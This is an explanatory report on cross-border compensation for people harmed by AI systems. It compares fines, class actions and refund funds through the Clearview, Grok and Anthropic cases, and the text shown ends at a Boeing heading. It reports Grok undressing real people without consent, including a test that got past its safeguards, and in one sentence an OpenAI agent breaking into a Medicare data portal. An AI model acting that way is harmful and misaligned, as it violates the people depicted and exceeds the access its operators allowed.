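# Compensation for People Harmed by AI Systems When the Penalty Is Imposed Abroad

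## How a penalty in one country can leave victims in another unpaid

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually offer them in many countries at once, so a single fault can harm people in all those countries. Public authorities, however, act country by country. The enforcing country is the one whose regulator, prosecutor or court penalises the company. Victims abroad are people harmed by the same conduct who live outside that country. A penalty does not by itself entitle victims abroad to anything. Some share in the money, some have to bring or join a claim of their own, and some lose an existing claim through a foreign settlement.

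Foreign bribery, where prosecutors in one country punish a company for bribing officials in another, suggests how large the gap can be. The Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR), a joint programme of the World Bank and the United Nations, counted 395 bribery settlements between 1999 and mid-2012, worth $6.9 billion. Nearly $6 billion of that came from settlements outside the country whose officials had allegedly taken the bribes. Only about $197 million, some 3 percent, had been returned to the affected countries or ordered returned (StAR 2021). U4's *Monetary sanctions in foreign bribery cases*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, cites the law professor Matthew Stephenson, who thinks it misleading to measure compensation as a share of all sanctions because the two arise through different legal routes.

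### Penalty, compensation and orders to stop

A penalty is money that a public authority takes to punish or deter, and the state keeps it unless a rule provides otherwise. For example, when the European Commission fines a company for breaking competition law, the fine goes into the general EU budget and member states pay correspondingly less the following year. This benefits taxpayers, whether or not they dealt with the company. Authorities can also confiscate the proceeds of an offence or make a company surrender its illegal profits (disgorgement). U4 notes that some legal systems allow this money to go to victims.

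Unlike a penalty, compensation is based on what a person has lost and goes to that person. Many regulators have no power to award it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cannot do so even when it believes an organisation has broken the law. The injured person has to ask the organisation to pay and, if it refuses, go to court.

An order to stop a harmful practice does not require anyone to pay money. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, which protects future shoppers but does not help past ones. For some victims, an order is still worth more than a payment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, distinguishes between stopping a harm, restoring the person to their earlier position,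 compensating them, and preventing the harm. All of these count as redress, meaning anything that remedies the harm to a person, including deleting or correcting their data.

People harmed by AI systems rarely receive compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,060 incidents submitted to a public repository of AI failures before December 2024. Fines or other punishment followed in 114 incidents, about 11 percent, and compensation in 65, about 6 percent. By far the most common response was a public statement from the party responsible, in 51 percent. These figures are approximate because a language model did most of the coding, agreeing with human coders on 87 percent of actions, and because a repository built from news reports will miss private settlements.

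### National regulators and worldwide services

A regulator gets its powers from national law and answers to a national government, so it tends to describe its successes as benefiting people in its own country. *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an American official calling the deal a major victory for "American children and parents". Refunds, too, often go to people in the regulator's own country. In October 2026 the FTC began sending $15.8 million to 2.1 million customers of the cash-advance app Cleo AI, and *Cleo AI Refunds* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes those eligible as US customers.

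The US Code (2019) allows the FTC to seek "restitution to domestic or foreign victims" of unfair or deceptive practices if the practices are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involve material conduct there. An American AI company that misleads customers in Brazil from an office in California could well be covered, but the law does not guarantee that the FTC would seek restitution for those customers.

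Brazil, or any other country, often has the legal power to penalise the company itself, but the company's staff, records and bank accounts may all be abroad. Guido Scorza, a commissioner at Italy's data protection authority, told a conference in 2025 that no international convention ensures that a US company complies with an Italian decision. According to IAPP (2025), a €20 million fine on the American facial recognition company Clearview AI had gone uncollected for more than two years. The Italian authority did block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from operating in Italy, though Scorza said it could do little more once the company denied that European data protection law applied to it. A country can block a service from its own market without the company's help, but collecting the money that victims need is much harder.

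Compensation is also harder to get when a company builds its product on a model developed in another country. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can pursue the local firm under local law, but the American developer's responsibility remains unsettled. The local firm may also have less money than the developer.

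### Routes to payment

A victim abroad has five main ways of getting paid:

- A redress fund is money that a regulator or prosecutor obtains from the company and pays out to victims. People abroad share in it only if the terms of the fund include them and the agency can find them.
- A foreign class action is a lawsuit in another country in which a few people sue for a defined group. A victim abroad who falls within the definition may collect a share, and the result may bind her as well.
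- A collective settlement is a deal between the company and an organisation that represents the victims, which a court then makes binding on the whole group. The Netherlands has had a procedure for this since 2005, under a law known as the WCAM, and companies have used it to settle with people in many countries.
- A claim at home is a case in the courts of the victim's own country, brought alone or with others. If it relies on an infringement that an authority has already found, lawyers call it a follow-on claim.
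- A pooled fund collects contributions from companies, insurers or governments and pays victims without making each of them prove fault. Tran discusses the scheme for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines, which covered countries with weak courts and insurance markets, as one possible model for AI.

### What a group case does to people outside the country

Suppose a company in country A runs an AI budgeting app and overcharges one million subscribers by $40 each. Of these, 600,000 live in country A and 400,000 in country B. A few subscribers bring a class action in country A on behalf of all one million.

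If the case is opt-out, all 400,000 people in country B belong to the group unless they withdraw by a deadline. If it is opt-in, only those who sign up belong. If 20,000 sign up, the other 380,000 get nothing from the case but keep their right to sue.

Suppose the case is opt-out and the company settles for $20 million, or $20 per person before costs. In return, the group members give up their claims against the company in a clause called the release. Ana, who lives in country B, never saw the notice and never applied for her $20. A year later she sues at home for the full $40, and the company shows the court the release.

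Her case now depends on recognition, which is when one country accepts that a judgment from another binds the parties or can be enforced. If the court in country B recognises the foreign judgment as binding on Ana, she loses her $40 claim and receives nothing for it. Otherwise, she can continue her case. Recognition can also help her. If she wins at home but the company has no assets there, she will need a court in country A to recognise her judgment before she can collect.

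### How foreign enforcement helps and hurts

Evidence is often the most useful thing a foreign case produces. Authorities can compel a company to hand over documents that no individual could get, and a published decision may set out what went wrong. Claimants can't always use all of this material. European competition law restricts their use of settlement submissions and of leniency statements, in which companies confess in exchange for a lower fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). A foreign settlement can also weaken the argument that a safeguard is impossible. After Meta agreed in the United States to restrict teenagers' use of its social media, Australian officials said the agreement showed that companies have the tools to protect young people, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settlement Opens New Front in Global Fight Over Social Media Harm* (2026).

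Sometimes the foreign case compensates the victim directly. In 2015 British prosecutors settled with Standard Bank over a bribery scheme in Tanzania, and the bank paid the Tanzanian government $7 million in compensation on top of a $25.2 million fine. The loss was easy to calculate because it matched the $6 million consultancy fee used as the bribe, plus interest. Losses caused by AI systems rarely match a known sum in this way.

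Foreign enforcement can also push a company to settle with people the case left out. In 2022, a British court ordered the commodities trader Glencore to pay a £280 million penalty but refused Nigeria's request for compensation, ruling that only the prosecution or the defence could ask for it. Nigeria then negotiated directly with Glencore and obtained $50 million in 2024, according to U4. The penalty probably strengthened Nigeria's bargaining position, although a government has much more leverage than a person with a complaint about a chatbot.

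However, a large fine can use up a company's money before victims are compensated. The EU's legislators asked the European Commission to report on whether competition fines leave companies unable to compensate injured parties in full. This risk should be smaller with a technology giant than with a start-up whose main asset is an app. A release, as in Ana's case, can do more damage than a fine because it ends the claim even when the company can easily afford to pay.

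An investigation can last for years, and a victim who waits for the result may miss the deadline for suing at home unless local law pauses the time limit. Waiting is often unnecessary. The ICO's *Are there other routes I can take?* states that people in the UK can file a court claim before or during the regulator's involvement.

People may also assume that a penalty abroad closes the matter. In 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay $3.7 billion to France, the UK and the US over bribery. None of the money went to victims in the countries where the bribery took place. The authorities reportedly said victims could still claim, but the legal scholar Campbell, whom U4 cites, thought the requirements were so onerous that such claims were unlikely to go ahead.

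### Why AI harm is hard to compensate

AI systems can cause a large number of small losses. The Cleo AI refund comes to about $7.50 per customer, too little to justify hiring a lawyer, especially in another country. People may not even recognise a small loss as a wrong. Someone rejected once by hiring software is likely to put it down to bad luck, because discrimination shows up only when hundreds of rejections are compared.

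Other harms can be serious without causing any financial loss. A fund that bases payments on what customers spent would give nothing to the victim of a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image of a real person such as those that users made with the chatbot Grok. But UK data protection law allows compensation for distress, and North Carolina lets a person shown in such an image sue for damages and for an order destroying it, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes. A victim may well want that order before the damages.

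She has probably never used the product, either. The same is probably true of the Australian mayor in Tran's account, whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a foreign bribery scandal and who considered suing for defamation but did not. The FTC says its refunds depend mainly on a reliable list of customers, with contact details and the amount each person spent. Non-users are not on such a list. They also seem to sue less often. Xiao and colleagues found that affected users started legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27. Non-users do have the advantage of never having accepted the company's terms of service, including any limits on lawsuits.

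Finally, the explanation for the harm is usually in the company's own records. Teachers in Houston who suspected that a scoring system had misjudged them could not check, because the software company treated its algorithm as a trade secret. Some people may not even know that an AI system was involved. *Between Niti and Nyaya* examined policy documents from American states and found none in effect under which the claimant it considered would have an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used or to have an AI-related error corrected. A victim abroad faces the same secrecy, and the only outsider who has seen the records may be a foreign regulator.

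## What victims have received in AI cases so far

Three AI cases that affected people in many countries are advanced enough to compare. They concern the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, and the pirated books that the AI developer Anthropic copied. Authorities and claimants have pursued the companies in all three cases, but only the authors' case against Anthropic has led to a large cash settlement.

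### Clearview AI: fines that pay nobody

Clearview collects photographs of faces from public websites and social media without asking the people in them, most of whom have probably never heard of the company. Its software converts each face into a set of measurements. A customer, now usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian digital rights group.

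In May 2021 campaigners complained about Clearview AI to the data protection authorities of five European countries. *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a log kept by Privacy International, one of the complainants, records the results. The French authority ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in France, fined it €20 million in October 2022 for ignoring the order, and added €5.2 million in May 2023. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022. Austria's authority found Clearview's practice illegal but did not fine the company. The Dutch authority, acting on its own initiative and on separate complaints, decided on a €30.5 million fine in May 2024, according to a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. The fines from France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands total €95.7 million.

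Clearview had not paid any of this by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. In October 2025, noyb reported that the company was still ignoring the EU decisions and had not challenged them in court. Clearview has no offices in the EU and no assets there for the authorities to seize.

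Even full payment would not have given money to anyone in the database. The orders to delete photographs would have helped them more, but Clearview appears to have ignored those as well, arguing that it can't tell from a public photo whether someone is French. That makes it hard to find every French resident among billions of images, but it doesn't excuse failing to answer people who identify themselves and ask what the company holds on them. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had left two such requests unanswered, and a reporter who sent one for Solomon got no reply either. In a separate German case, the company said it had deleted certain data, so it could evidently do this for some people.

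In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If prosecutors take it up, executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. That threat may influence them where fines have not, but the complaint aims to punish them rather than compensate victims.

Clearview contested its fine only in the UK. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, ruling that UK data protection law did not cover Clearview's activities. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal disagreed, holding that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that selling to foreign police and government agencies does not place a company outside the law's scope.

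Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The dispute is still about territorial scope, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), an announcement from a London barristers' chambers. The Upper Tribunal had sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal, so a win for the ICO would not by itself settle whether the fine stands. A win would still help anyone in the UK who wanted to sue Clearview, because the company could no longer argue that UK data protection law does not apply to it.

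### Clearview AI: a settlement for people in the United States

People in the United States came closer to getting money. They began suing in January 2020, after *The New York Times* exposed Clearview AI, and eleven of their cases went before one federal judge in Chicago, who approved a settlement in March 2025. The settlement class in the Northern District of Illinois case, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, covered people of any nationality who lived in the United States at some point between July 2017 and June 2024 and whose faces were in the database. A Greek student who spent 2019 in Chicago would have qualified, but her parents in Athens would not, even if Clearview had copied all three faces from the same photo.

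Under the settlement, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview rather than cash up front, because the company had little cash to offer. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, reported that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. In a bankruptcy, secured creditors would have been paid before the class. The stake was worth $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 estimate of $225 million for the whole company.

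That money would arrive only if Clearview went public, merged or was sold, or if a court-appointed settlement master acted. The master could sell the class's right to payment to an investor or, until 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the final approval. The lawyers would take 39.1 percent of any proceeds, and class members would have to apply for a share of the rest.

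Clearview did the same thing to all the applicants, but how much each received depended on where in the country they had lived. Illinois residents got ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia got five, and everyone else got one. Suppose the stake brings in its estimated value, about $31.5 million remains after the lawyers are paid, and 100,000 people apply from Illinois, 200,000 from the three five-share states and 700,000 from the rest of the country. Each share is then worth about $11.67, so an Illinois resident receives about $117, a Californian $58 and someone in Ohio less than $12.

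The difference comes from state law. Illinois's biometric privacy statute entitles a person to $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proof of a larger loss. California allows $750 for the commercial use of someone's likeness without consent. People elsewhere could claim only that Clearview had enriched itself unjustly at their expense. The appeal judges called that claim speculative, and the rules for it vary from state to state.

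Two class members from outside the four favoured states, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, objected and appealed. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, set aside the approval because of who had negotiated the settlement (*In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, 2026). Every class representative who endorsed the deal lived in one of the favoured states, and no lawyer was responsible for representing only the people outside them. The settlement fund was fixed, so each extra share for Illinois reduced the payments to other class members.

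The judges did not find the ten-to-one ratio unfair. They thought the Illinois claims were probably the strongest and noted that equal shares would have been unfair to Illinois residents. But the court had no way to judge whether a weaker claim was worth a tenth, a fifth or a third of a strong one, because nobody had negotiated for the people receiving the smaller shares. All eight original representatives had also refused the settlement, and the lead lawyers had then replaced them, which the court considered a possible warning sign.

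Two other objections failed. According to *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a case page from Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented the objectors, they complained that the deal required class members to endorse the activity they were suing over, because they would earn most if Clearview found more customers and searched more faces. The Seventh Circuit took the point seriously but thought that without the deal, Clearview would probably go bankrupt and class members would receive little or nothing. The objectors also wanted an order restricting Clearview's business. The judges said that an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with the Illinois statute, and that the class probably could not have won more without a trial.

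The case is now back with the Chicago trial court, and the class has no approved settlement to collect from. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* notes that 23 state attorneys general had opposed the rejected settlement and describes the parties as returning to negotiations. They may agree on a similar deal with a separate representative for the one-share group, or on a quite different one. If they keep the cash option, the trial judge will have to examine Clearview's finances directly, which did not happen the first time.

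Europeans who had never lived in the United States were outside the class, so they had no share in the settlement and gave up no claims. They still had an indirect interest in the outcome, because the European fines and the American settlement both depended on the same small company's resources. The fines exceed the estimated value of the class's stake. If European authorities had collected them, there might have been nothing left for the Americans.

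Canadians are further behind. Clearview operated in Canada from 2019 until July 2020, where its users included the federal police, and suspended the service after someone filed a proposed class action. The Federal Court of Appeal revived that case in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action UK fine*. The case is still far from a judgment, and Canadian claimants may face the same shortage of money.

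### Grok: an order to stop, without damages

The Grok case moved much faster than Clearview's, and a court acted before any regulator had finished its work. At the end of December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social media platform X could have Grok edit images posted there. Many users asked it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a sample and counts images, not the number of real people depicted.

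The company restricted the tool in January, first to paying users and then through technical blocks. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, did not think this was enough. It wrote to Grok's developer xAI and to X on 4 February, sued on 24 February and got a ruling on 26 March. The companies' lawyers had categorically denied that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without consent, but the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes a test that refuted this. On 9 March Offlimits uploaded a photo of a man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without checking whether he had agreed.

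The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing or offering child sexual abuse material there. The American company behind X may not offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaks the first prohibition. The Irish company that runs X in Europe must comply with both prohibitions. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million per company and €30 million in total.

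Any such money would go to Offlimits rather than to the people in the images. Offlimits did not ask for damages, which made the case easier to bring because Dutch law sets lighter entry requirements for a foundation that pursues a public interest without claiming money. It did not have to name its supporters or show how many people it spoke for. It recovered €2,226.57 in legal costs. A Dutch woman who wants compensation for an existing image will need a separate case. The interim ruling may help her, since the judge found that undressing people in images without their consent breaches European data protection law. But the judge also said that an order to stop does not require the companies to be liable for the images themselves.

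The order protects people based on where they live, as the Clearview settlement did, but it also covers images spread abroad. The judge reasoned that if X spreads an undressed image of a Dutch resident in Brazil, the harm still occurs in the Netherlands. The order does not cover a Brazilian woman whose image circulates in Brazil. She would benefit only if the companies changed Grok everywhere, which may be simpler than working out where each person in a photograph lives. The companies told Offlimits that their January safeguards already applied worldwide, but the test on 9 March suggests that those safeguards were not reliable.

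Claims for money have begun elsewhere. In the United States, a proposed class action over the images covers only people in that country, so neither the Dutch resident nor the Brazilian could collect from it. In the UK, the Labour MP Jess Asato has taken a claim to the High Court. A judgment in her favour could guide other British claims, but it would not award money to anyone else.

Regulators are investigating the same events. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened its own investigation in the same month, and Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry into X. The investigations could lead to orders or, in Europe, large fines, and may uncover evidence of what the companies knew and when.

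### Anthropic: payment for registered books

In the third case, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion. It had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and three American authors sued in California. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was lawful fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled while facing a trial over the pirated copies. Judge Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, which allowed the lawyers to begin notifying the class.

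The settlement pays roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, before legal fees and costs, and authors often have to split the payment with their publishers. The number of works is far smaller than the seven million copies partly because many copies were duplicates and the class definition excluded many others. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US Copyright Office registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of its publication.

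The definition has no residence requirement. A Kenyan novelist whose New York publisher registered her book on time qualifies on the same terms as an American. A Kenyan novelist whose book was published only in Nairobi and never registered in the United States gets nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded both books. She had no particular reason to register, because in most countries copyright arises as soon as an author writes something down, and an international treaty, the Berne Convention, bars its members from requiring foreign authors to register for it. American publishers routinely register books, so in practice the registration requirement favours authors with an American edition.

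The lawyers drew the line at timely registration because American law requires it for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The owner of a foreign work can sue without registering it, but cannot claim these damages. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 for wilful copying. Paying $1.5 billion was worthwhile for Anthropic because it risked owing such sums on hundreds of thousands of books. A novelist who had not registered her book would have to prove her actual loss, which might be little more than the price of one copy, and she could not recover her lawyers' fees under the copyright statute.

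An author outside the class keeps her claim, because the release binds only class members. The alternative is to include unregistered works at a lower rate, as a settlement over articles in electronic databases did before a federal appeals court in New York rejected it in 2011. As the Seventh Circuit recounts, the New York judges accepted that the unregistered claims were worth less but could not know how much less, since nobody had represented those claims alone. The Clearview settlement failed for the same reason. Leaving the weaker group out avoids this problem and protects its members from settling for too little. But for an author whose claim would cost more to pursue than it could bring in, a small payment would probably have been worth more than the right to sue.

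### Where each group stands

Some incidents may leave no one with a loss to claim for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The table shows the position of people in the Clearview and Grok cases by where they live. It leaves out the Anthropic settlement, whose terms are the same in every country. That settlement pays only for books registered in time in the United States. The Clearview fines in EU countries were unpaid when journalists and campaigners last reported on them in 2025.

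| Place of residence | Clearview | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ten shares each in a settlement whose approval an appeals court set aside | Proposed class action for people in the United States |
| California, New York, Virginia | Five shares each in the same settlement | Same proposed class action |
| Rest of the United States | One share each in the same settlement | Same proposed class action |
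| Canada | Proposed class action, revived in 2025 | Privacy commissioner's inquiry |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine, under appeal; no compensation | Jess Asato's own claim; Ofcom investigation |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, unpaid; no compensation | Court order protecting residents, without damages; European Commission investigation |
| France | €25.2 million in fines, unpaid; no compensation | European Commission investigation |
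| Italy and Greece | €20 million fine in each country, unpaid; no compensation | European Commission investigation |
| Austria | Finding of illegality without a fine; criminal complaint | European Commission investigation |

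## Where penalty money goes and when victims abroad share in it

If Clearview AI paid its European fines, the money would go to public bodies in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands. Italy gives half of the data protection fines it collects each year to the regulator, which spends them on inspections and public information. A European Commission fine on X over Grok would reach the EU budget only after any appeal, during which X could pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

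In the United States, civil penalties normally go to the Treasury. Most federal criminal fines go into the Crime Victims Fund, which Congress created in 1984. The fund mainly pays for support services and compensation schemes in the American states. It helps crime victims in general, so a person abroad can't claim from it merely because the company that harmed her paid the fine.

American authorities can redirect penalty money to victims in several ways, and some of their redress funds have paid people in more than a hundred countries.

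### Why courts refuse to collect foreign fines

Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines, even when a regulator can't find any of the company's assets at home. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, in a case about a captured slave ship. A fine is an exercise of state power, so a court that collected a foreign one would be enforcing another government's policies on its own territory. Countries can agree on exceptions, and EU members collect some fines for one another, but no such agreement helps Europe's regulators collect from Clearview.

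Many American states have put the rule into statute by adopting a model law, the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act of 2005. It lets the winner of a foreign lawsuit collect in the state, but it excludes any part of a judgment that is for taxes or for "a fine or other penalty". New York, where Clearview is based, has adopted this law. Even if a French court confirmed the French regulator's fine, the statute would not help the regulator collect it in New York.

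The exclusion depends on the purpose of the payment and who receives it. In the 1880s a creditor named Huntington won a New York judgment against Attrill, a company director, under a law that made directors personally liable for company debts if they signed false statements. Attrill had property in Maryland and Ontario, and argued that the New York law was penal. The US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, which heard the Canadian appeal, both disagreed, because the money compensated a private creditor. According to the commentary on the 2005 model law, a judgment that compensates private individuals likewise does not count as a penalty just because a public authority obtained it.

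A federal appeals court in California applied this reasoning in 2016 to a French order about photographs of Picasso's works. A French court had ordered an American publisher to pay about €2 million for continuing to infringe the copyright after being told to stop. The appeals court held that this was not a fine because the money went to the copyright owner. The periodic penalties in the Dutch order against Grok are similar, because any money would go to the foundation Offlimits. If xAI owes such a penalty, Offlimits could try to collect it in California, but the statute covers only final judgments and the Dutch order is interim.

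Canadian courts have also helped a foreign regulator preserve money for victims. In 2012 the FTC sued the operators of a debt relief scam and had their assets frozen, and Canadian police then seized more than $2 million of those assets. A Quebec court agreed in 2013 to hold the money while the American case continued, and the FTC brought it to the United States in 2015 to pay refunds. The FTC believes no Quebec court had done this before for an American case. A regulator that asks for compensation therefore has a better chance of collecting abroad than one that imposes a fine.

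### Fair Funds for investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can use penalties to compensate harmed investors. Before 2002 it could return a wrongdoer's illegal profits to investors, but penalties had to go to the Treasury. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then allowed the SEC to combine penalties with those profits in what it calls a Fair Fund. Since 2010 it has been able to create a Fair Fund from a penalty alone.

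The SEC or a court orders the company to pay and sets up a fund. An administrator then drafts a plan that defines who lost money and how to calculate the loss, and the public can comment on it. Once the plan is approved, the administrator contacts investors, checks their trading records and pays them. Any remainder usually goes to the Treasury. The SEC does not have to create a fund, and its rules let it send the money straight to the Treasury if finding and paying investors would cost too much relative to the amount available.

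Suppose an AI company lies about what its product can do, its share price falls when the truth comes out, and investors lose $120 million. If the company pays a $30 million penalty into a Fair Fund, each investor recovers about a quarter of their loss, before costs. An investor in Oslo who bought the shares in New York would normally qualify on the same terms as one in Boston. An investor who bought them on a foreign exchange might not, depending on the plan. A Fair Fund for investors in the oil company Shell became linked to a Dutch settlement for investors outside the United States.

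A Fair Fund does not compensate the product's users. In 2024 the SEC imposed penalties totalling $400,000 on two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. Even when the SEC pursues an AI company, it deals with investment losses. Someone wrongly rejected for a job by that company's software would have no claim on the fund.

Investors also receive much less than the sums the SEC announces. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC obtained orders for $8.2 billion and distributed $345 million. The two figures come largely from different cases because distributions take years. More than half of the $8.2 billion came from a judgment against a bankrupt cryptocurrency company.

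### Remission: how Western Union's victims got their money back

The US Justice Department can use a process called remission to give victims the money a criminal forfeits. Its largest funds have paid many foreign victims. By the end of 2024, the fund for victims of the financier Bernard Madoff had paid $4.3 billion to nearly 41,000 people and organisations in 127 countries.

The money transfer company Western Union is a closer parallel to an AI company, because the people who deceived the victims were its customers. They posed as grandchildren in trouble, lottery officials or online lovers, and persuaded people to send money through Western Union. Some of the company's agents took part in the scams, and it let them keep working. In 2017 Western Union accepted responsibility for aiding and abetting wire fraud and forfeited $586 million. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if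 it met certain conditions, which it did.

The Justice Department wrote to more than 500,000 potential victims and invited them to apply. Its *Department of Justice Begins First Distribution of Funds Recovered Through Asset Forfeiture* announced the first payments in 2020, three years after the forfeiture. They came to about $153 million for more than 109,000 people in the United States and abroad. A second round of applications opened in March 2022 for people who had missed the first. By late 2024 the department had paid over $420 million to more than 175,000 victims, an average of about $2,400 each. All of them recovered the full amount they had sent. The department did not say how many lived abroad.

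That left around $165 million, before any costs, and the department opened a third phase in 2026. The first two phases covered transfers up to 19 January 2017, the date of the agreement, while the third extends to 9 March 2020, according to *$586M Western Union Fraud Victim Remission Phase 3*, a guide on a consumer news site (Levine, 2026). In May 2026 the administrator sent approval letters to some people whose earlier applications had failed because their transfers were too recent. Everyone else had until 19 August 2026 to apply. Applicants did not have to be American and could claim for transfers in foreign currencies. Levine expected the first payments in late 2026 or early 2027.

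Western Union's records made it possible to pay people in so many places. Every transfer had a ten-digit number, a date and an amount, so an administrator could check a claim from Manila as easily as one from Ohio. The loss was the amount sent. Older claims were harder to prove because, according to Levine, the company keeps transaction records for only ten years. A person who sent money in 2010 and had lost the receipt would have needed other evidence, such as a bank statement.

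The full amount did not include Western Union's fees or victims' incidental expenses, such as phone bills. The department's regulations for remission also exclude physical injuries, and they require that the crime directly caused a financial loss of a specific amount. Even victims who meet these requirements have no right to remission. The Attorney General decides whether to grant it, and courts rarely review the decision.

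Under these rules, some victims of an AI company in a similar position could recover money for their harm and others could not. Suppose prosecutors prove that a company knowingly kept selling criminals a tool for cloning voices and faces, and it forfeits its profits. A Canadian who sent $5,000 to a fraudster using her grandson's cloned voice could apply for that amount. If the same criminals put another Canadian's face into a pornographic video, she could not recover anything for her distress, though she could perhaps recover any money she had paid them to take the video down.

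### FTC refunds and the foreign share

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 gives the FTC authority to seek restitution for foreign victims. Very little of the money the FTC returns goes abroad. In a 2023 report to Congress, the FTC stated that its cases had returned nearly $12 billion to victims since 2017, of which a little over $14 million, or about 0.1 percent, went to people in more than 110 other countries.

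Reported losses abroad are far larger. Between January 2015 and June 2023, according to the same report, people outside the United States made more than 900,000 reports of cross-border fraud, where the consumer and the business are in different countries. They reported losses of about $2.7 billion. Many of the businesses had no American connection, so the FTC could not have pursued all of these cases. Still, the gap suggests that foreign victims rarely benefit from its powers.

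The FTC can recover money from an international fraud when it tries, as it did with a sweepstakes company called Next-Gen. The company sent tens of millions of letters that falsely told people they had won or were likely to win a prize and asked for a fee of $9 to $139.99. Victims in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and elsewhere lost more than $110 million. The FTC and the state of Missouri sued in 2018 and later distributed nearly $25 million.

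Americans and Canadians received cheques worth $19.2 million. The FTC worked with foreign agencies to send British victims debit cards worth about $630,000. People in more than 50 other countries got letters explaining how to claim their share of $4.7 million through PayPal. They had to do more than the Americans, and anyone who had no PayPal account or mistook the letter for another scam might have received nothing. This one case accounts for more than a third of the $14 million that the FTC reported sending abroad.

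The FTC's power to obtain refunds for anyone shrank in April 2021. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a court to stop an unlawful practice, and for four decades the FTC had also relied on it to obtain court-ordered refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court ruled that the section does not authorise courts to order payment. The SAFE WEB Act lets foreign victims share in restitution where it is available, but does not create a separate right to it.

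The FTC can still obtain refunds under section 19 of the same act, in two main ways. If a company breaks one of the specific rules the FTC enforces, such as the rules on online subscriptions or on collecting data from children, the FTC can go directly to court. Otherwise it has to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Three-year deadlines apply. The FTC had accused the cash-advance app Cleo AI of breaking the online subscription law as well as deceiving customers, which helps explain why it could still get them refunds. A company whose chatbot gives careless medical advice may not have broken any such rule.

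Companies can also agree to pay refunds in a settlement, but they have less reason to agree when a court could not order them to pay.

The SAFE WEB Act expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, as it did in 2012 and 2020. The FTC warned that without the act it would lack clear authority over many matters involving foreign commerce. It has asked Congress to make the act permanent and to restore the power it lost in *AMG*.

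### Boeing: a fund negotiated for bereaved families

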